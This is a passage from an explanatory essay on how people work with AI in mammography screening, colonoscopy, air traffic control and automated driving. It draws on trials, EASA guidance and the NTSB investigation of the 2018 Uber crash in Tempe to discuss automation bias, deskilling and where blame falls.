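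The rule was simpler than learning to defer because it used the AI's estimate of the woman's risk and didn't try to predict whether a second radiologist would catch something the first had missed. Even so, ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that the rule reduced the number of readings by 44% in an early analysis and increased the number of cancers detected by 29% in a later one.

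Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse than standard reading, and the upper limit of 1.18 just met that standard.

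ecancer reported that AI support reduced cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%, but the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18%, so the trial doesn't establish any reduction. The AI-supported group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but the researchers present these figures as descriptive.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Based on the published rates, radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening in the AI group and 260 in the other, while about 82 and 93 interval cancers were diagnosed before the next screening. Screening with AI therefore found some 75 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found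 at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused trouble. Sensitivity rises with every extra cancer that screening finds, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

For a hospital deciding whether to adopt this arrangement, MASAI is much stronger evidence than CoDoC's simulations, because its results already include any effects of the AI on radiologists' attention or judgement. But the trial introduced extra attention to high-risk images and marks on the images at the same time, so it can't show whether one or the other led radiologists to find more cancers. A hospital that adopted only one might get a different result.

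### When the doctor and the AI miss the same cancers

An AI can be less accurate than a doctor and still be useful if it misses different cancers. Suppose a doctor misses 20% of cancers and an AI misses 30%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 6% of cancers (20% of 30%). In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) does the same calculation for laboratory hazards and argues that safety researchers are wrong to reject an AI just because it scores badly by itself.

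Now suppose that the doctor sees the AI's output and looks less carefully where it has found nothing. If she misses half of the cancers that the AI misses, both miss 150 out of 1,000 cancers instead of 60. That is still fewer than the 200 she would miss alone, as long as she acts on every cancer the AI flags. If she misses more than two thirds of the cancers that the AI misses, the pair does worse than she would alone.

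A doctor and an AI can make the same error even when the doctor doesn't defer to the AI, because a small or faint tumour is hard for either to see. Even an AI whose output the doctor never sees is therefore unlikely to reach the 6%. Radpour recognises that shared errors are the greatest danger, but expects an AI that only advises or checks to make errors largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. That may be true of an AI that raises an alarm after a person has finished, but it looks doubtful when the person sees the AI's opinion alongside the image.

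*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the second situation. Most of the team were radiologists, but one member was a researcher at a business school in Amsterdam who studied knowledge and innovation. The team asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

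| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, chose the wrong category in just over half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong, which is close to the rate of deference in the example. The inexperienced radiologists did so in 80% of such cases, well above the two-thirds rate at which a partner stops being useful.

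But these aren't rates of missed cancer, because an answer one category away from the truth counted as wrong, and some of the false suggestions exaggerated the danger, which would lead to unnecessary tests rather than a missed tumour. The radiologists saw an AI suggestion for every image, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done on the same 12 without one. Some of the errors may have happened because those images were unusually hard, not because of the AI. Only five of the participants were very experienced.

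As in the Rutgers X-ray study, the high share of wrong suggestions may have kept the radiologists more alert than they would be in a clinic. But in a clinic they would be responsible for real patients, which might also make them more careful. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal the study appeared in, lists safeguards Dratsch suggested. They include showing the AI's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and giving users a sense of accountability.

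Another remedy is to have the AI sort cases in the background, as the radiologist Pascal Baltzer suggested in an editorial on the study, reported by AuntMinnie. A doctor who never sees a suggestion can't copy it, so dividing the cases this way could protect against automation bias. It wouldn't remove the problem completely, because in an arrangement like the MASAI trial's, a radiologist who knows she is the only reader can infer that the AI rated the woman low-risk, and may look less carefully. The trial's results suggest that any such effect was smaller than the benefits of AI support, at least in the Swedish programme.

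### Does the doctor stay as good?

A rule that learns from doctors' past readings also assumes that their skill won't change. But it may decline, because people lose skills they don't practise, as Bainbridge argued about operators. The best-known evidence of this in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

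In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

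The review found no other direct evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills, and it treats this result as an early signal. The study did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so a change in season or type of patient could explain some of the fall. Once a centre has an AI, the patients examined without it may also differ from those examined with it. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT-Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution. Even if the AI was the cause, three months seems a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen and searched less actively without them. Such a habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but patients would be no safer in the meantime.

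A newer Norwegian trial didn't find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the percentage of examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and reasons for the examination, the less experienced doctors' final rate was no better than their first, so they had apparently neither learned from the AI nor lost skill because of it.

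The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors for longer, and its comparison was planned in advance, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. It counted a different type of finding, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Doctors who benefit more from an AI may see a larger drop in performance when it is switched off.

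If skill does decline, a system that divides the work could make matters worse. In the example with 1,000 mammograms, suppose the doctor now reads only the 200 dense breasts and her error rate on them rises from 6% to 11%. Adding the penalty for using her time gives 13%, which is more than the model's 12%. The old rule would keep sending her those cases, and the pair would make 56 errors instead of 46. Retraining the rule on her recent readings would be worse in the long run, because the new rule would send her no cases and she would lose her remaining practice. A hospital could prevent this by giving doctors a random sample of ordinary cases to read without the AI. This would keep both their skills and the estimates up to date, but it would take some of the time the AI was meant to save.

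## Air traffic control: fitting AI advice to the controller

An en-route air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart within a block of airspace called a sector, usually by at least five nautical miles if they are at the same height. When two aircraft are on course to pass too close, she has a few minutes to decide which one to turn, which way and how far. Such a conflict usually has several safe solutions, unlike breast cancer screening, where a woman either has a tumour or doesn't, and experienced controllers differ in which solution they prefer. A controller may therefore resist a safe turn proposed by an AI because she would have done something else.

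The European research project MAHALO (Modern Air Traffic Management via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation) worked on this problem until November 2022. It began with a human-factors question, whether AI advice should be conformal, transparent or both, according to the official summary, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. The team came from Delft University of Technology, Linköping University, Sweden's air navigation service, the Italian company Deep Blue and the Center for Human Performance Research in the Netherlands. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes the project's main experiment.

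### Familiar advice and explained advice

Conformance is how closely the advice resembles the controller's own way of solving a conflict. If she normally turns one aircraft right so that it passes behind the other, conformal advice proposes that turn. Transparency is how much of the reasoning behind the advice the display shows. Conformance might reduce the need for transparency, because a controller hardly needs an explanation for something she would have done anyway but may want one for an unexpected turn.

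An earlier project, MUFASA, tested conformance without any machine learning. Sixteen controllers solved conflicts in a simulator and later received what looked like a computer's advice. Some of it was a replay of their own solutions, disguised so that they wouldn't recognise it. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than non-conformal ones, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But a replay only works for a conflict the controller has already solved, so for a new one the software has to predict what she would do.

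### Learning one controller's habits

The MAHALO team used a method that other researchers had tried on twelve novices. It uses a solution space diagram, which shows an aircraft's possible speeds as green rings and marks in red the headings that would lead to a conflict. Each time a person solves a conflict, the software saves the diagram as a small image (128 by 64 pixels in MAHALO) and labels it with what the person did. MAHALO's labels divided turns of up to 45 degrees either way into sixteen bands, most of them five degrees wide, so a turn of 15 degrees to the right by aircraft A was labelled "aircraft A, 11–15 degrees". A convolutional neural network, a type of deep learning model suited to images, learns to predict the label from the image. Given a new conflict, it proposes the turn that this person would most likely choose.

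In the study with novices, models trained on one person's data did better than models trained on everyone's data combined. The individual models worked best for people who solved conflicts consistently, which suggests that the approach is limited for people who have no consistent habits to learn.

MAHALO ran into this limit with professional controllers. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice (six traffic situations, six times each). That was too little data to train a stable personal network, and most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, which direction they turned it and how much room they left. The researchers therefore built the personal models by hand, looking for patterns in each controller's six solutions to the same conflict, so the personal advice in the main experiment did not come from machine learning.

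The researchers had enough data for a group model, which learned from 720 solutions in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden (the Swedish version also used the Italian data). A third model was not based on controllers' habits. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to tune an established algorithm that steers each aircraft as if other aircraft repelled it and its destination attracted it. The researchers optimised this model to keep aircraft apart with the smallest possible detour.

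### Controllers in Italy and Sweden

Thirty-four controllers took part. The researchers discarded faulty data from two, which left 18 in Italy, with an average of about 21 years' experience, and 14 in Sweden, with about 17. Four to six weeks after the first session, they returned to supervise an AI agent that did the routine work, such as accepting flights into the sector and clearing them to climb. When the agent detected a conflict, it proposed a turn.

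The advice came from the personal, group or optimised model, and the display had three levels of transparency. The simplest showed only a line for the new heading. The next added the solution space diagram, and the fullest also explained the advice in words, including the intended distance between the two aircraft. Each controller saw all nine combinations of model and transparency level in each of two conflicts. They could accept the advice, alter the turn or change an aircraft's height, and in Sweden they could also reject the advice. They rated how far they agreed with the advice, how similar it was to their own solution, how well they understood it, and their workload. The researchers also measured response times and how far the final separation differed from the one proposed.

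| Simulation and conflict | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, conflict B | 7.7 nautical miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised, ahead of group |
| Sweden, conflict B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, ahead of optimised |

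Personal advice did well in Sweden but not in Italy. In the Swedish conflict A, controllers responded faster to it than to group advice. In the Italian conflict A, controllers changed the proposed separation by an average of 1.6 nautical miles when the advice was personal and only 0.5 when it was optimised. Workload differed between types of advice in only one of the four comparisons, the Italian conflict B, where it tended to rise as the advice became less personal.

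One reason for the mixed results is that "optimised" meant different things in the two countries. The Italian version proposed a small turn 20 seconds into the exercise, while the Swedish version came after more than a minute and a half and kept the aircraft much further apart. Another reason is that the personal advice didn't always seem personal to controllers. In the Italian conflict A, with the simplest display, they rated it less similar to their own solution than the optimised advice.

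The Italian result could support conformance after all, because controllers preferred the advice that seemed most like their own solutions, whichever model produced it. But people may also say that advice resembles their own solution because they like the advice. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the advice with the controllers' earlier decisions instead of asking controllers how similar it seemed. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes AI advice more acceptable, but these results can't establish that. CORDIS reports more cautiously that the effects were "not in a uniform direction".

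### Why an explanation can lower acceptance

Transparency had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded to advice. The team had expected better responses when the display explained more, but responses tended to be worse. Their explanation is that the fuller displays made it easier to see what separation the advice aimed for. A controller who likes to leave ten miles between aircraft might accept a heading shown without explanation, but change it once she sees that it leaves six.

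To explore this, the researchers split the controllers at each site into two groups by how close their usual separation was to that of the optimised advice. With the fullest display in the Italian conflict B, the typical controller in the closer group left the proposed separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.6 nautical miles. As transparency increased, the closer group's approval generally stayed the same or rose, while the other group's fell.

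This pattern makes sense, but the evidence is weak. The groups had only seven or nine members each, and the researchers looked for the pattern after seeing the data. Seven measures, four conflicts and three displays gave 84 possible comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. The paper reports eleven significant comparisons, one of which went in the opposite direction.

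If the explanation is right, lower acceptance doesn't mean the display failed. CORDIS describes a thought experiment in which an AI gives poor advice and transparency should make controllers accept less of it. Lee and See's idea of calibrated trust would require the same. The actual experiment included no deliberately faulty advice, so it showed how often controllers accepted the AI's advice but couldn't test whether they could tell when to reject it. Each exercise was also short, with a single conflict and no radio calls, so controllers had more time to study a diagram than they might on a busy shift.

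### Advice that agrees with you

A controller may readily accept advice that conforms to her own way of working, but if it only proposes what she would have done anyway, it can't improve on her decision. A personal model learns her bad habits along with her good ones, and she is unlikely to notice the bad ones in its advice because they look normal to her. Shared errors like these also limit an AI's value as a second reader of mammograms.

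A model that imitates a controller's usual solutions could still help her when she is tired or has several conflicts to deal with at once. It might also save time, which can matter more than finding the shortest detour. Westin and colleagues point out that when time is short and several solutions are safe, what counts as optimal is partly subjective, and safety depends more on whether the controller can cope with the workload. Disagreeing with the software's choice of which aircraft to turn could then do more harm than a slightly longer route. The researchers see little reason to personalise advice where the best solution is clear or where controllers already agree.

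Personalised advice may also change the habits it is meant to copy. CORDIS warns that such advice could steer controllers towards a particular way of solving a conflict. MAHALO's advice was always to turn one aircraft, which didn't suit controllers who prefer to turn both slightly. Even a controller who rejects the advice must first compare it with her own plan, which can add to the work the tool was meant to reduce.

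As a compromise, Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust certain settings of an optimising system, starting with how much separation it aims for. The controller would then get advice with a margin she is comfortable with, while the software could still find a turn she hadn't thought of. This would need far less data than a personal network, because the controller could set the margin herself. But somebody would still have to decide how much each controller could change the margin, since wide margins use up airspace and narrow ones leave less time to correct a mistake.

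### The regulator's levels of authority

Before software like this can advise controllers on live traffic, regulators need evidence that it is safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in March 2024 as Issue 02 of its AI concept paper. The guidance classifies AI by how much authority a person gives it rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. EASA has since added a Level 0 for AI that works in the background (EASA, 2026).

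| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Adds to what the person can perceive or know | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A (cooperation) | Carries out a fixed share of the tasks to help with the person's goal | Directs and oversees it, and can override it |
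| 2B (collaboration) | Works with the person on a shared goal, with tasks changing hands as needed | Oversees it and can override it |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors it remotely as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

MAHALO's advice on conflicts would probably count as Level 1B, because the controller decided what to do with it. But the agent that accepted flights and cleared them to climb acted on its own under her supervision, which is closer to Level 2A. One screen can combine two levels, so a controller needs to know which tasks the software is doing. The 2024 guidance therefore allows either the person or the AI to have a given task, but not both at once.

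EASA considers accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2, so a person who oversees a Level 2 system is still accountable for what it does. This is reasonable only if she has the time and information to step in. The agency seems to recognise this, since it says in its 2026 account that just placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how the design handles alerts, explanations, override and training.

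The human-factors chapter of the 2024 guidance covers explanations for users, teamwork between people and AI, interface design, and managing errors and failures. It defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information in suitable detail and at the right time. Engineers and accident investigators need a detailed account of how a model works, but a controller needs only what helps her understand and anticipate its behaviour while she works.

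Research on air traffic control supports the distinction. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a replay tool that lets controllers and instructors review an AI agent's decisions step by step. The researchers consider this detail essential for checking the agent and building trust, but an unnecessary burden during routine work. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud as they watched two AI agents run a simulated sector. The display showed which aircraft each agent treated as relevant to its decisions. One agent had treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk, and a controller pointed out that the difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". Seeing the relevant aircraft let the controllers work out why the agent was being too cautious. They were watching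 rather than controlling traffic, so the study supports using this type of display to test an agent more than to work with one on a shift.

### What certification would ask of a personal model

EASA's guidance also asks developers to show that their training data are representative and that a model works on cases it hasn't seen. This is a large but familiar task for a model shared by a whole control centre. If each controller had a personal model, the developer might have to do it dozens of times, with only a few examples from each person, and redo it whenever a controller's habits changed. A shared model with an adjustable margin would be easier to certify, because engineers could test it across the whole range of settings before anyone used it.

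The type of learning also matters, because the 2024 guidance covered mainly supervised learning, the method behind MAHALO's group model. It left reinforcement learning, which produced the optimised advice, for a later issue. It also said EASA would at first accept machine learning only outside the most safety-critical functions. *Solution space path planning* (2026) says learning-based methods still need much more work before controllers can use them in operations.

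The rules are still unfinished. In response to the EU AI Act, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. For AI at Levels 1 and 2, they cover testing and assurance, human factors, and ethics. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had ended in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is due to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

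In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, says that a person overseeing some Level 3 systems would intervene only when the system alerted them, which is the role Bainbridge warned about.

A later European project, HAIKU, included human-factors specialists and tried to design with these levels in mind. Its 15 partners worked on six AI assistants, including one to help tower controllers with routine tasks for approaching aircraft. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers September 2022 to February 2024, says that the team developed a framework for testing the assistants, linked it to EASA's levels, and completed a first round of tests on all six. The summary is evidence that the disciplines worked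 together, but it doesn't show whether the assistants helped, because it gives no figures for their effect on controllers' decisions or workload.

### Complacency and manual skill

MAHALO's sessions were too short to show what happens to controllers after years of working with automation. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, studied this question for a doctorate in aviation law and described her findings in an article published by allAfrica. She surveyed controllers in South Africa, the United States, Canada, Europe, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. They reported complacency, overreliance and declining manual skills, and said their workload rose when automation failed.

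The controllers also said they didn't trust AI to do their work, but none of them knew how their organisations were already using it, so their stated distrust can't have guided how they relied on those systems. Most said that their automated systems didn't work well together and that they used unofficial workarounds. Hendrikse reports that this led to incidents in which aircraft came closer than they should have, and asks who would be liable if a workaround contributed to an accident.

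Her article doesn't say how many controllers answered, and a survey can't measure skill. She also cites a 69% rise in South African general aviation accidents in 2021–22, but people flew less the year before, during the pandemic, and the figures don't show that automation in control centres was involved. Still, her respondents' concerns match what human-factors researchers have long predicted. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* reports that aviation professionals also told EASA they were worried about losing skills to AI.

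Loss of skill would be a particular problem for personalised advice. A personal model learns from solutions a controller worked out herself. Once she accepts most of its suggestions, her recorded decisions increasingly reflect the model's advice, and retraining on them would teach the model to reproduce its own advice. Like doctors who share screening work with an AI, controllers would need to keep handling some cases unaided, perhaps in a simulator.

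## Automated driving: the Tempe crash and meaningful human control

The air traffic controllers who tested MAHALO could change the software's advice before any aircraft turned. In an automated car, the software acts first, and the person in the driver's seat has a few seconds to notice a mistake and correct it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated car. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and a trained operator was behind the wheel.

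The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates transport accidents in the United States to find out why they happened, and its rules bar it from assigning blame. Its investigators used the car's sensor data, video of the operator and records from her phone to examine human performance as well as the road and the vehicle.

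### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The system used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. On routes that Uber had mapped in advance, it did all the driving, including turns and traffic lights, while the operator supervised. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing the road about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

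The software first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. The typical goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
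| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. As Herzberg walked across the road, the software treated her as a new object after each change and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept the same classification long enough to calculate a direction, it treated her as travelling along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would.

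The car's software never classified the woman it struck as a pedestrian. Even the correct classification might not have been enough, because the software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for this hazard, but its engineers had not built it into the software's predictions.

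### Why the car did not brake

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to suppress hard braking for one second in such an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the pause began.

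After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without using its full permitted braking to lessen the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the published speeds shows that removing the pause alone would not have prevented the crash. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, and it needed about 27 metres to stop at the maximum braking Uber allowed (7 metres per second squared). Even if full braking had begun instantly, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. Removing the pause would therefore have reduced the impact speed by much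 less than instant full braking. Most of the chance to save her came in the four seconds before, while the software kept changing her classification.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its standard system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, in an independent track test in Britain, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot.

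The NTSB accepted that Uber had technical reasons for several of these choices, but criticized the company because each one removed a layer of protection and nothing replaced it. Once the software misjudged a pedestrian, the operator was the only remaining protection.

### The operator and her employer

Rafaela Vasquez, then 44, had worked for Uber as an operator since June 2017. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had never disciplined her. Before setting off that evening, she took a phone from her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console. Her account with a video service streamed a television show from 9:16 p.m. until just after the crash at 9:58.

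While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the impact. She last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked after the impact.

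The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. It allowed for the curve just before the site, where drivers tend to look along their own lane, and checked at night that the streetlights were bright enough. It concluded that Vasquez could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Uber had made her job harder a few months earlier. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed the second person so that it could run more cars, and gave the remaining operator a tablet that made recording simpler. She now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and she no longer had a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or objected to her watching a television show.

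Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Through these checks, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Its policy called for dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

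Efrati reports in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* that five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, warned the group's top executives that the software was dangerous, that operators lacked proper training and that some kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. The NTSB did not find that a lack of knowledge or experience contributed to this crash, but the retraining of the nine operators is consistent with Miller's complaint about discipline.

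Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, and had no experience in safety management. A human-factors specialist could have told Uber that people are poor at monitoring a reliable machine, since Bainbridge had explained why in 1983. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk.

### One person convicted

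The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash. So did Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

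Visual Expert argues that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which emphasised how much worse people perform when they supervise a car than when they drive it. The criticism has some merit. The estimate of two to four seconds is for an attentive driver, who knows that the car will not slow down unless she brakes. An attentive supervisor who notices the pedestrian may wait to see whether the software brakes. Uber made such a wait more likely by expecting its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. But the criticism doesn't clear Vasquez, because she was not watching the road at all.

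Prosecutors decided whether to charge Uber before they decided whether to charge the operator. The county where the crash happened had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. She thought the video of the collision was probably misleading, and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Eight months later, the NTSB adopted its report, which listed many failings by Uber.

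Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyer asked the judge to recognise that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

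Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested the competing accounts of what she was looking at. Her lawyers said she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records show she was not using it. If her lawyers' version is true, she was still looking away from the road, but at something her employer had given her to use.

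Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing within days of the crash. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, as Fortune (2019) reported. But the only person convicted of a crime was the safety driver, who had the least say over how Uber ran its tests.

### How well the moral crumple zone fits

Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) after studying several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She argues that blame in such cases can wrongly fall on someone who had limited control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the moral version "protects the integrity of the technological system" at the operator's expense, according to a passage quoted on the blog Memex. If the public concludes that an operator was careless, people may not ask whether the machine or the company was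 at fault.

Airline pilots are an older example. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but American regulations make the pilots responsible for all of it. The Observer column reproduced on Memex applied the idea to the Uber operator, the pilots of a crashed Air France aircraft and the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

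The definition makes two claims, and both are debatable in Vasquez's case. The first is that the person had limited control. Vasquez could take over the car at any moment by touching the brake, accelerator or steering wheel, and an attentive person would probably have had time to do so. In that sense she had more control than the term suggests. But she had no control over the braking rules, the lack of an alert or the removal of the second operator, and these determined how much depended on her attention.

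The second claim is that the responsibility was misplaced. Vasquez knew that Uber banned phones, and her training had taught her why she was there. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in monitoring that occurs when a machine rarely fails. One weakness of this explanation is that the show started streaming about three minutes before the car reached the public road, so she did not drift into watching it out of boredom during that trip. But complacency could have built up over the 73 earlier runs, since someone who expected to have to intervene would have been less likely to start a show.

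How much Vasquez deserves the blame depends partly on how other operators behaved. If most of them watched the road for a whole shift, she was unusually careless and the blame fits. If many of them looked at their phones, her conduct was a predictable result of the job, and punishing her would do little to prevent the next crash. Uber could have found out by sampling its recordings, but it rarely looked at them. We know from the 18 violations it found that the problem was not unique to her, but not how common it was.

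The concept therefore fits the outcome of the case better than it fits Vasquez's conduct. She could have stopped the car and was at fault, but her fault may have made it easier to overlook everyone else's, much as a clinician's error can make the clinician a liability sink. Someone who deserves some of the blame can still receive too much of it. Elish's term is most useful here for prompting people to ask who else could have prevented the crash, but it can mislead them if they take it to mean that an operator is blameless.

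Cases like this may become more common. In 2022 California prosecutors charged a driver with vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla, with Autopilot on, ran a red light and killed two people. NHPR reports that this was believed to be the first felony case against a driver using partial automation.

### Drivers who watched and still crashed

After the crash, Uber put the second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The system also alerts a supervisor, who reviews the video. This system would very likely have caught Vasquez early in the trip. But an experiment with Volvo cars, published in the year of the crash, suggests that watching the road is not enough.

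*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments in which 106 people drove on a test track in cars with highly reliable automation that they were supposed to supervise. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not deal with the obstacle, so the driver had to act.

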